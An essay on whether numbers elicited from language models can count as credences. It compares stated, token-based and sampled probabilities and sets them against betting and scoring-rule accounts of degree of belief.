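# Reading degrees of belief from AI systems that never place bets

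## What a credence is and how a number is obtained from a language model

A doctor describes a patient to a chatbot, asks "How likely is it that this patient has diabetes?" and gets the answer "70%". It is not obvious what this number measures. It might be an estimate of the share of similar patients who have the disease. It might express how strongly the chatbot believes that this patient has it, if chatbots can have beliefs. Or it might only be the sort of figure that people tend to write after such a question, in which case the doctor can learn very little about the patient from it.

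In philosophy, a *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is a claim that is either true or false. It runs from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A doctor with a credence of 0.7 in "this patient has diabetes" thinks diabetes more likely than not but would not be astonished by a negative test. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, routinely attribute credences to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call this practice puzzling because credences are normally mental states that, together with a person's desires, explain what the person does, and a language model does not obviously have mental states. A more neutral term is *elicited probability*, which means any number that someone obtains from a system as its probability for a proposition, whether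 or not the number reflects a credence.

### Credence, chance and accuracy

Objective chance is a feature of the world, so a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the hour even if nobody has ever thought about it. The patient either already has diabetes or does not, so strictly speaking no chance is left, but a doctor who has not seen the blood test can reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that the patient has it.

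In medicine, the usual substitute for a chance is a frequency. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) grouped the patients in a public diabetes dataset by their recorded features, with at least 100 people in each group, and treated the share of each group with the diagnosis as the true probability. Their notation distinguishes this true probability, the agent's subjective belief, and the number the agent reports when asked. All three can differ. For example, if 40% of patients with the same recorded features have diabetes, a doctor may privately think the chance is 60% and tell a nervous family it is 30%.

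Accuracy is also different from credence, because it depends on what turns out to be true. A credence of 0.7 in a false claim is still a credence, and Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith. A dataset can also yield excellent forecasts without having beliefs, as a printed table of diabetes rates by age and weight can.

The accuracy of a probability estimate is little help in deciding whether it expresses a belief. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same pneumonia case 100 times. Its median estimate before any test result was 72%, and the middle half of its answers lay between 69% and 78%. These are poor estimates of frequency, since the reference range was 25 to 42%. The median among 553 clinicians was even further off, at 80%,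 but nobody would conclude that the clinicians had no beliefs about pneumonia.

*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of having a disease, 70% have it. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated.

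*Coherence* is agreement with the laws of probability. For example, the numbers for "has diabetes" and "does not have diabetes" must add up to 1, and the number for "has diabetes and high blood pressure" cannot be higher than the number for "has diabetes". Coherent numbers can still be far from the truth, because coherence concerns only how the numbers relate to one another.

### From text to a probability distribution

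A language model takes text as input and computes what is likely to come next. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street describe it, the model first replaces each input token with a long list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens that occur in similar contexts. A series of layers then adjusts each list based on the other tokens in the text. The last layers use the adjusted lists to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After the input "Does this patient have diabetes?" the probabilities might be 0.70 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "No", with the remaining 0.02 spread over thousands of other tokens.

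These probabilities come from training. Developers run the network on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and at each point an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. It then changes the network's internal settings slightly so that this token would have received more probability. A network that becomes good at this also learns a great deal about the subjects of the text, since information about medicine helps it predict the end of a sentence about insulin. Developers then train most chatbots further to follow instructions and answer questions. Models with this extra training are called "instruction-tuned".

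To write an answer, the program picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature*, chosen by the user or the provider, controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures bring all tokens closer to an equal chance. The chatbot's "70%" was picked in the same way, so another run might have produced "65" or "80". This is why GPT-4 gave a spread of answers to the same pneumonia case.

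### Three ways to read off a number

Keeling and Street sort the usual methods into three groups, and the diabetes example can illustrate all of them. The simplest method, which requires only access to a chatbot, is to ask "How likely is it that this patient has diabetes?" The figure in the reply, here 70%, is the *stated probability*.

The *answer-token probability* is the probability that the network gives to a particular answer before the program draws any word, such as the probability of "Yes" after the question "Does this patient have diabetes?" Not every provider makes these probabilities available. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had to leave Claude and Gemini out of a comparison begun in 2024 because neither supplied them. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference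 Distributions* (2026), most providers show them only for the few most likely tokens. Even where these probabilities are available, Keeling and Street argue, they belong to words, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition, and "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would all affirm the same proposition.

The *sampling frequency* is the fraction of "Yes" answers a model gives when asked the same yes-or-no question many times, each time in a new conversation. If 70 of 100 answers are "Yes", the sampling frequency is 0.70.

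With one-word answers, a temperature of 1 and no other restriction on sampling, the sampling frequency must approach the answer-token probability as the runs accumulate, because each run draws its answer with that probability. At a temperature of 0 the two no longer match, since all 100 runs give "Yes" although the network is unchanged. They also differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each run then reaches its "Yes" or "No" through a different text. The stated probability has no mechanical link to either measure. The network computes "70" as a continuation of one question and "Yes" as a continuation of another, and no step in the computation makes the two agree.

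In practice, a model's stated probability and its token probabilities often disagree. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the hospital records of 660 patients into text and asked two models to state how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Separately, they asked whether the patient had the condition and read the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" options. The token reading fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient, although the true rates of the three conditions were 43%, 16% and 11%. For heart failure, the smaller model's stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by 0.59 on average, against 0.21 for its token readings. Neither method separated sick patients from healthy ones better than chance, so the token reading had the smaller calibration error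 here while carrying almost no information about the individual patient. Both models are now old, and the numbers should not be taken to describe current systems, but the study shows that two ways of reading a model's credence can give very different probabilities for the same proposition.

The gap between stated confidence and answer-token probability has a clearer direction on hard exam questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) had five small open models answer hard ten-option questions and then say how confident they were. Average stated confidence exceeded average answer-token probability on the same questions by 25 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. On easier tests, neither readout was consistently better calibrated. The models had only three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than the systems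 most people use.

Sampling frequencies tend towards the extremes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 runs at a temperature of 1, yet when they asked for the distribution itself, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. On some of their tasks, the most likely token was more than a million times as probable as the next. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same near all-or-nothing pattern in every model tested. The prompts in these experiments prescribed the distribution, which makes it easy to describe and different from a belief about a patient. But the results do show that a model can give the same answer every time while stating its probability as 70%.

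A person can reasonably give the same answer every time while being unsure of it. Someone who is 70% sure that a patient has diabetes, and who must answer yes or no, should say "yes" each time because it is the better guess. We would therefore expect a hundred identical answers from a credence of 0.7, and also from a credence of 0.99. Counting the answers reveals a degree of belief only if they vary in proportion to it, and we need an argument for expecting that they do.

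Researchers have not settled which readout is the most trustworthy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared all three in one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 graduate-level science questions. The average gap between confidence and correctness was 0.30 for the sampling frequency, 0.32 for the stated probability and 0.39 for a token-based reading, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. With so few questions, and a usable stated probability on only 39 of them, this ordering is weak evidence about which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons had opposite results, and finds that the best readout can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

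Two readouts can disagree even if they measure the same underlying state, just as two poor thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected token-based and verbal confidence for the same answers from four models. Each measure separately helped predict whether a model would decline to answer when allowed to. From the network's internal activity, they concluded that both measures lose information the network contains. This is some evidence that the measures have a common source, but not yet that the source has the structure of a credence.

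### A system that never bets

When the doctor says "70%", she has something to lose. She can bet on it, her reputation suffers if she is often wrong, and next week the laboratory will tell her how this case came out. The best-known attempts to define "credence" exactly rely on such stakes. One defines it as the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the claim. Another defines it as the number a person would report to get the best score for accuracy.

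The chatbot has no money to stake and loses nothing when the patient turns out to be healthy. It usually keeps no memory between conversations, so the laboratory result never reaches it. Training penalised the network for misplaced probability, but only in guesses about the next token in existing text, and training ended before the doctor asked her question. Adding "you will win $100 if you are right" to the prompt doesn't give the system a use for $100. Economists who elicit beliefs from people can assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues think any comparable assumption about a language model is hard to justify, and they design their tests not to need one.

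A language model's lack of memory between conversations also has an advantage. Asking a person for a probability can change what they do afterwards. Yamin and colleagues point out that a researcher can ask a model for the probability in one conversation and for a decision in another, and repeat both as often as needed, without the earlier answers influencing the later ones.

How much it matters whether the system has a credence depends on how the number will be used. If the doctor is only deciding whether to order a blood test, a figure with a good record is enough, whatever produced it. Developers who want a system to be honest about its own uncertainty need more, because, as Keeling and Street stress, a model could produce well-calibrated figures merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. So whether the system has a credence for the "70%" to report is a separate question from when people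 can rely on the number.

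## The view that a credence is a fair betting price

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently worked out the idea that a degree of belief is a betting price. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, and it was published in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had a complete account by 1928 and published a well-known version in *La prévision* (1937).

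Ramsey came to betting by ruling out other ways to measure a belief. John Maynard Keynes had argued that probability is a logical relation between propositions, which people can perceive. Ramsey answered that he could not perceive it and suspected that others could not either, since they agreed so little about particular cases. He also denied that the strength of a belief is the intensity of a feeling, because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling. Gillies, in the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, gives the example of a slice of bread. He feels nothing in particular about it, but he is sure that it will nourish rather than poison him, and he eats it without hesitation.

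Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bets are convenient actions to measure because their terms are already numbers. He also thought that people are in a sense betting all their lives. Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they had too little confidence that it would.

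### Buying below 0.70 and selling above it

Take a ticket that pays $1 if the patient has diabetes and nothing otherwise. The doctor's *fair price* for the ticket is the price at which she is indifferent between buying it and selling it. Suppose that her credence is *c* and the price is *x*. If she buys, she gains 1 − *x* if the patient has diabetes and loses *x* if not. Weighting each result by her credence gives her expected gain:

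*c*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *c*)*x* = *c* − *x*

If she sells, her expected gain is *x* − *c*. With a credence of 0.70, she expects to gain 10 cents by buying at 0.60 or selling at 0.80. Only a price of 0.70 gives her no reason to prefer either side, so her fair price equals her credence. The size of the prize should make no difference. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, define the betting rate as the price of a fair bet divided by the prize, so a fair price of $7 for a ticket that pays $10 also gives 0.70.

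A psychologist can measure someone's fair price by asking them to name a price before the psychologist decides whether they must buy or sell at it. Gillies illustrates this with a share dealer. If the dealer knows that a customer wants to sell, he will quote less than he thinks the shares are worth, and if he knows that the customer wants to buy, he will quote more. If he doesn't know which, he has no such reason to quote too low or too high. But he has no strong motive to be honest either, because if he thinks the two cases are equally likely, his expected gain is zero whatever price he names. Still, his true valuation is the only price that protects him from an expected loss whether the customer buys or sells.

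Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, states the same idea in terms of *utility*, which is a measure of how much someone values an outcome. Writing U for utility, he arrives at this formula:

credence = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

If the doctor values the ticket at 70% of the way from nothing to $1, her credence is 0.70. The formula gives the number a meaning that a feeling of conviction could hardly have, since a credence of 0.70 is twice a credence of 0.35 because the ticket lies twice as far up the scale. Elliott doesn't think this is a good definition of credence as it stands, but he points out that almost every formal theory of decision contains the formula or a close variant, sometimes with an extra term for attitudes to risk. If these theories are even roughly right about people, the link between how strongly people believe something and how much they value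 a bet on it is not a coincidence.

The fair price equals the credence only if the value of money is proportional to its amount over the range of the bet. Suppose someone has total savings of £500 and values wealth at its square root, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. With a credence of 0.70 in an event, this person would pay at most about £317 for a ticket that pays £500 if the event happens, but would not sell one for less than about £372. These prices are 0.63 and 0.74 of the prize, so no single price is fair. For a £5 ticket, both prices are within a penny of £3.50, so the problem practically disappears. Ramsey worried that people might not bother to think about such small stakes. Gillies replies that a psychologist can usually find a stake small enough to be harmless and large enough to be taken seriously. When de Finetti had his students name prices for Italian football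 matches, he invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

The person must also neither like nor dislike betting for its own sake. A doctor who thinks it wrong to gamble on patients will refuse the ticket at any price, and one who enjoys gambling may pay 0.75 for it even though their credence is only 0.70.

Someone must also be able to settle the bet. No finite number of observations can establish that a law of nature holds everywhere and always, so a ticket on such a law would never pay and would be worthless even to a physicist who was almost certain of the law. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure in many cases but makes an exception for universal laws.

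Finally, the bet must not change the belief it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's "problem of interference" is that it may do so. If a laboratory technician offers to sell the doctor a cheap ticket on diabetes, she may suspect that he has seen the blood test and lower her credence before she can act on it. A bet can also change how likely the event is. For example, a ticket on whether she will finish a report by Friday gives her a reason to finish it.

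### A system with no interest in the payoff

Suppose a system does not care whether it has $1 or nothing. Then U($1) and U($0) are equal, the ticket has the same value as both, and Elliott's formula gives 0/0. Such a system is indifferent between buying and selling at 0.10, 0.70 or 0.95, and nothing makes any one of these prices its credence. If a credence is a fair price, and a language model has no interest in any payoff, then it has no credences. To reject this conclusion and keep some version of the betting view, one must show either that models do care about something or that the view does not require an actual interest in the payoff.

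One reply is that Ramsey spoke of what people are *prepared* to do. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a doctor who has never bet can still be disposed to buy the ticket at 0.60. So the fact that a chatbot never places bets does not by itself show that it lacks degrees of belief. This reply answers a crude version of the argument but leaves the main difficulty. Ramsey proposed as a law of psychology that people weigh the good and bad outcomes that depend on a proposition by their degree of belief in it. The doctor's disposition to buy comes from her belief together with her wish for money. A model may be disposed to write "buy" at every price below 0.70, but this disposition to write a word shows how strongly the model believes something only if writing the word serves some end.

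Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological version with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This makes the causes of a choice less important, but still assumes an agent with utilities to maximise.

Another reply appeals to hypothetical bets, which differ from both real bets and merely described ones. In a *real bet*, the bettor gains or loses something depending on the outcome. A *hypothetical bet* is one that nobody has offered, and the question is what the person would do if somebody did. A *merely described bet* is a text about a bet with a request to choose, after which nobody pays anything, such as a questionnaire that begins "Imagine that you could buy a ticket." A person's answers to such a questionnaire are still useful evidence about what that person would do with real money, because the person already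 wants money and can imagine winning or losing it.

A language model without memory between conversations would respond to a real bet almost exactly as it responds to a described one. Given the same prompt, the network computes the same next-token probabilities whether or not anyone later transfers $100. We can therefore find out what the model would do if the bet were real by describing the bet, and adding the money teaches us nothing new. We could instead ask what the model would do if it *wanted* the money, but that question is about a different system. The answer bears on the present model's credences only if that other system would have the same beliefs.

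### Prizes in place of money

The betting view can work without money. Ramsey thought money a poor measure of value and showed how to use a person's preferences among outcomes of any kind instead. Someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B can be offered two gambles on a proposition whose truth does not matter to them in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. One gamble yields A if the proposition is true and B if it is false, and the other does the reverse. If the person is indifferent between the gambles, their credence in the proposition must be ½, since any other credence would make one gamble seem more likely to yield A.

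Ramsey could then use this proposition to measure values. If the person is indifferent between a third outcome, C, and an even gamble on A or B, then C lies halfway between A and B in value. Repeating this step divides the scale of value as finely as we like, and the betting formula then uses these values to give credences in all other propositions. Gillies prefers small bets in money, because he finds it unrealistic to require people to rank whole possible courses of the world. For a language model, the method has an earlier problem, which is its assumption that the subject prefers A to B.

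Leonard Savage, an American statistician, built the most influential theory of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The theory starts from preferences between *acts*, which have a consequence for every way the world might be. Going out without an umbrella, for example, leads to a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains. A person finds event E more probable than event F if they would rather have a prize depend on E than on F. Savage listed conditions on preferences under which these comparisons fix exactly one set of numerical probabilities. These conditions are demanding. Elliott notes that one requires preferences over every act that can be defined by assigning consequences to states, however strange, and another requires events that can be divided without limit. A further condition, a version of which Elliott finds throughout the literature, is that the person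 is not indifferent between everything.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the construction in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) by adding gambles whose chances everyone knows, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. The person can then compare a bet on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, directly with a bet on the wheel.

The simplest use of this idea is the *reference lottery*. The doctor chooses between two offers. The first gives her a prize if the patient has diabetes. The second gives her the same prize if a wheel stops on a winning section, which happens with chance *p*. If the prize is worth *v* to her and no prize is worth 0, then the bet on diabetes is worth *cv* and the spin of the wheel is worth *pv*. As long as *v* is greater than 0, she should choose the bet when *c* is greater than *p* and the wheel when *c* is less than *p*. She therefore switches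 at *p* = *c*, regardless of how much she values the prize.

Suppose the doctor chooses the bet on diabetes when the wheel offers a chance of 0.5, and the wheel when it offers 0.9. She then chooses the bet at 0.65 and the wheel at 0.75, so her credence lies between 0.65 and 0.75. If each new chance is in the middle of the remaining range, seven choices narrow her credence to an interval smaller than 0.01. The prize can be $5 or a holiday, and she doesn't need to value money in proportion to its amount, because each gamble has only two possible outcomes. The method would even work with an unpleasant "prize", such as an extra night shift, because she would make the opposite choices but switch at the same point.

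The reference lottery works only if the prize is worth the same to the person choosing whether or not E is true. Suppose the prize is a box of chocolates, E is that she has diabetes, and she is 70% sure of E. If she would enjoy the chocolates half as much with diabetes, her switching point would be about 0.54 instead of 0.7, because the bet pays only if she has it. She must also trust the wheel and have no special liking for gambles with known chances. Many people do have such a liking, which makes their switching points too low.

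The reference lottery removes a large obstacle for language models, because we don't need to know how much a model values $100, or whether it values $200 twice as much. But the model must value the prize at least a little, and the method gives us no way to check that it does. If *v* is 0, both offers are worth nothing to the model whatever the chance of winning, so its choices carry no information about *c*.

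### Beliefs without preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that betting dispositions are neither necessary nor sufficient for credences. They imagine a Zen monk who looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Mount Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so offering him a bet would be pointless. If such a monk is possible, a person can have degrees of belief without preferences, and therefore without fair betting prices.

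It is also possible to have prices without beliefs. A short program can buy every ticket offered below 0.70 and sell every ticket requested above it, whatever the ticket is about. The program has a stable price for "this patient has diabetes" and for "it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow", but nobody would say it has a view on either. This is a problem for anyone who takes the betting definition literally. De Finetti comes closest to doing so if, as he is commonly read, he defined probabilities by the procedure for measuring them. As Berkovitz explains, de Finetti rejected the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses about objective ones, so he could not object that the program fails to estimate a real chance.

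Elliott accepts that the monk refutes the strict view that a person's preferences at a given time settle what they believe. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs but are both indifferent to everything, so nobody could tell them apart by their preferences. He argues that the strict view would fail even if everyone had some preferences, such as not wanting to be kicked in the shins, because ordinary preferences can also fit more than one set of beliefs. The theorems that rule this out rely on very strong assumptions like Savage's.

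But Elliott doubts that many defenders of the betting view were ever so strict. Ramsey thought of beliefs as causes of preferences, so he didn't need to equate the two. Elliott proposes asking what a person would prefer if their beliefs stayed fixed and their desires changed. Suppose that Zee has a credence of 0.7 in E and Zed has a credence of 0.6, and that both come to value outcome A at 1, B at 0, and C at 0.7. Zee will be indifferent between C and a gamble that yields A if E is true and B if it is false. Zed will prefer C to the gamble, so the new desires reveal a difference in credence that was already there.

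Elliott illustrates the method with an imaginary robot, Robo, which has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Observers learn how Robo would behave if they changed the state of one compartment and kept the other fixed. Many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same behaviour. But each state of the belief compartment produces a characteristic range of behaviour as the desires vary, and Elliott argues that this range is enough to identify the beliefs.

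A language model resembles the monk in that it has no evident use for a prize. However, Eriksson and Hájek stipulate that the monk has beliefs, and readers find this easy to accept because he is a human who can see the mountain. The example supports the claim that an agent without preferences can have credences, but it gives no reason to think that a language model has credences.

Unlike the monk, who will not choose, a chatbot will choose between almost any two offers that a prompt describes. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence readings helped predict when models declined to answer, so some of these choices do vary with a measure of confidence. Whether such regularities amount to preferences is disputable. The monk is hard to interpret because he shows no behaviour, whereas the difficulty with a chatbot is that its plentiful behaviour can change with the character or goals that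 the prompt assigns.

This flexibility makes something like Elliott's test possible. An experimenter can instruct a model in one prompt to avoid missed diagnoses above almost everything else, and in another to avoid unnecessary treatment, while keeping the medical record and the network's internal settings the same. If a single probability of diabetes accounts for the model's choices under many such instructions, that probability works somewhat like the contents of Robo's belief compartment. But Elliott stipulates that Robo's two compartments are separate, and nobody has built a language model that way. The instructions and the medical record enter the network as one text, so a warning about missed diagnoses might change the model's estimate of the probability of diabetes as well as how much weight it gives to an error. When the choices shift, the experimenter therefore cannot assume that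 only the model's "desires" have changed.

### What a bet in a prompt can supply

A bet that is only described can still pose a choice whose right answer depends on a probability. Suppose a prompt describes two offers, one that gives a prize if the patient has diabetes and one that gives the same prize with a probability of 0.6, and asks which a person who wants the prize should take. Answering well requires estimating whether the probability of diabetes is above 0.6, and the model can do this without wanting anything itself. An experimenter can vary the 0.6 to find the point at which the answers switch. That point is an elicited probability, and it is useful because it comes from choices rather than from a direct question about likelihood. The lack of a stable switching point is also informative, because it means the choices do not reflect any single probability.

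It is unclear from the prompt whose probability this is. The model may be continuing the text as a cautious doctor would, or as a typical author of betting puzzles would. It may also have written "70%" a few lines earlier and then compared 0.7 with 0.6. In that case the choice only repeats the stated probability and is not independent evidence of a credence. Asking for the number and the choice in separate conversations prevents the model from reusing its stated number, although it may still work out a number before it chooses.

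A prompt cannot make the model want the prize, and putting real money behind the bet would not obviously help. If a developer connected a model to an account on a betting market, its bad bets would cost the developer money. A loss would appear to the model as a smaller balance in its next prompt, and we would need some further reason to think that it preferred a larger one.

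## The view that a credence is the report that scores best

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted to stop weather forecasters from adjusting their forecasts to get better ratings. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, explains how they could do this with temperature forecasts. A forecaster did best by announcing the most probable temperature if the rating counted how often forecasts were exactly right, the median if it used the average size of the error, and the mean if it used the root of the average squared error. Brier proposed that forecasters announce probabilities instead, and he devised a score that gave them no reason to announce anything but their best judgement.

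Others soon used such scores to find out what people believe. De Finetti imagined an oil company that asks a geologist how likely a site is to contain oil and makes the fee depend on the geologist's score. This suggests a definition of credence that does not mention bets. A person's credence in a claim is the number they would report if they faced the right kind of penalty, based on their report and whether the claim turns out to be true.

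### Which penalties lead to honest reports

A *scoring rule* sets a penalty (or, with the sign reversed, a reward) for every combination of report and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she holds. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. On the scoring view, a credence is the report an agent would give under a strictly proper rule.

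Brier's penalty for a single claim is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that the doctor has a credence of *p* that her patient has diabetes and reports *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the patient has diabetes and *q*² if not. Weighting each by her credence gives her expected penalty:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

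The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from her uncertainty about the patient, and her report doesn't affect it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is 0 if she reports her credence and positive otherwise. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1.

Without the squaring, the plain distance between the report and the outcome is an improper penalty. The geologist's expected penalty is then *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which for a credence of 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This falls as *q* rises, so she should report 1. The same is true for any credence above 0.5, and for any credence below 0.5 she should report 0. An oil company that used this penalty would therefore learn only whether the geologist thinks oil more likely than not.

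The *logarithmic rule* is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is much harsher than Brier's rule on confident errors. A report of 0.99 in a false claim costs 4.6, twice as much as a report of 0.9, and a report of 1 in a false claim costs infinitely much. Here are the expected penalties for someone with a credence of 0.7:

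| Report | Squared difference | Plain distance | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The expected squared penalty is quite flat near its lowest point. If the doctor's credence is 0.70, reporting 0.75 instead raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025, so she must care about very small differences for her report to match her credence exactly.

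She must also have coherent credences. Norton considers someone whose credences in a set of mutually exclusive outcomes do not add up to 1. If this person weights the possible penalties by their own credences, their best report is those credences rescaled to add up to 1. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in both "has diabetes" and "does not have diabetes" should report 0.5 for each. Norton describes this as a reward for lying. It is awkward for the view that defines a credence as the best-scoring report, because the reports can look coherent when the credences behind them are not.

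### A score as a bundle of small bets

A proper scoring rule is a collection of small bets. Savage developed this idea in a 1971 article, and *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy 2026), a set of lecture notes for experimental economists, explains it in steps. Suppose the doctor can choose between $100 if the patient has diabetes and $100 if the patient does not. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her choice shows whether her credence is above or below 0.5. Now add a guaranteed $75 as a third option. She will take it unless her credence is above 0.75 or below 0.25, so her choice places her credence in one of three ranges. More options make the ranges narrower. A strictly proper scoring rule is a menu with a different bet for every number from 0 to 1, and reporting 0.7 means choosing the bet labeled 0.7.

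For Brier's rule, the bets are the $1 diabetes tickets of the betting view. Suppose a machine will draw the price of a ticket at random between $0 and $1. Before the draw, the doctor names a number *q*, and she must buy the ticket if the price is below *q*. Someone who knew the diagnosis would buy at any price if the patient had diabetes and at no price otherwise. Compared with this person, the doctor loses on average (1 − *q*)²/2 if the patient has diabetes and *q*²/2 if not, which is half of Brier's penalty in each case.

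If the doctor has a credence of 0.7 but names 0.9, she has to buy at prices between $0.70 and $0.90, where she expects to lose 10 cents on average. The price falls in this range one time in five, so she expects exaggerating to cost her 2 cents.

Schervish proved a general version of this result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Weighting some prices more than others produces other proper scoring rules, and apart from some odd exceptions, every proper rule arises this way. According to *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), the rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every range of prices.

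The prices can stand for ordinary decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes a woman who dislikes getting wet more than carrying an umbrella, and who should take one if her credence in rain is above 0.4. Her decision is a bet on rain at a price of 0.4. Brier's rule gives equal weight to all such thresholds, and the logarithmic rule gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Someone considering fire insurance might prefer something close to the logarithmic rule, because the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of fire matters a great deal. On Levinstein's account, the right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face.

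Since the score consists of bets, the scoring view has the same difficulty as the betting view when an agent wants nothing. The doctor reports 0.7 because she prefers an expected penalty of 0.21 to one of 0.25. To an agent that doesn't care about the penalty, all reports are equally good.

Economists have found ways around some other difficulties. Someone who dislikes risk will take the certain $75 over a wider range of credences, so their choice reveals less about what they believe. Healy lists two remedies from Savage, keeping the payments very small or paying in chances to win a fixed prize. He also shows that a scoring rule can be expressed as choices involving 100 reference lotteries, with winning chances of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The experimenter picks one lottery at random and carries out the person's choice for it. All these remedies still assume that the agent wants the payment.

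### Accuracy without payment

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proposed using scores, without any payment, to measure a credence's *inaccuracy*, or its distance from the truth. A credence of 0.7 in a true claim is more accurate than a credence of 0.6, whether or not anyone gains from the difference. Richard Pettigrew, who developed this approach further, calls the underlying position "credal veritism" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. Credal veritism holds that accuracy is the basic virtue of a credence and that any other virtue, such as coherence, must derive from it.

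Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. The person in the earlier example has a credence of 0.6 in both "has diabetes" and "does not have diabetes". One of the claims is true and the other false, so the total penalty under Brier's rule is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 in both, it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The person could therefore know, without a blood test, that the coherent credences are more accurate. Likewise, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whichever claims are true.

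De Finetti had already reached a similar result with penalties. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he gave one argument from gambling and a parallel one from a quadratic score, and that both led to the same concept of coherence. Joyce added the claim that the argument is about truth alone, so that it applies even to someone who has no use for money.

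Norton objects that Joyce's argument is circular, because it works only with scoring rules that favour probabilities from the start. Suppose someone will draw one ball at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. If inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, a credence of ⅓ in each colour has a total penalty of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn, while a credence of 0 in each has a penalty of only 1. By this measure, it is more accurate to be certain that no ball will be drawn. That is absurd to anyone who thinks in probabilities, but plain distance is an ordinary measure of how far one number is from another.

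Norton shows that even small changes to Brier's rule undo the proof. When there are more than two outcomes, replacing the square with an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01 is enough. With an exponent of 4 and 28 possible outcomes, the best equal credence in each outcome is ¼, so the credences add up to 7. He concludes that the idea of accuracy alone settles very little, and that the result depends on the choice of scoring rule. He does not object to using proper rules to find out someone's credences, because there the experimenter openly assumes that the credences are probabilities.

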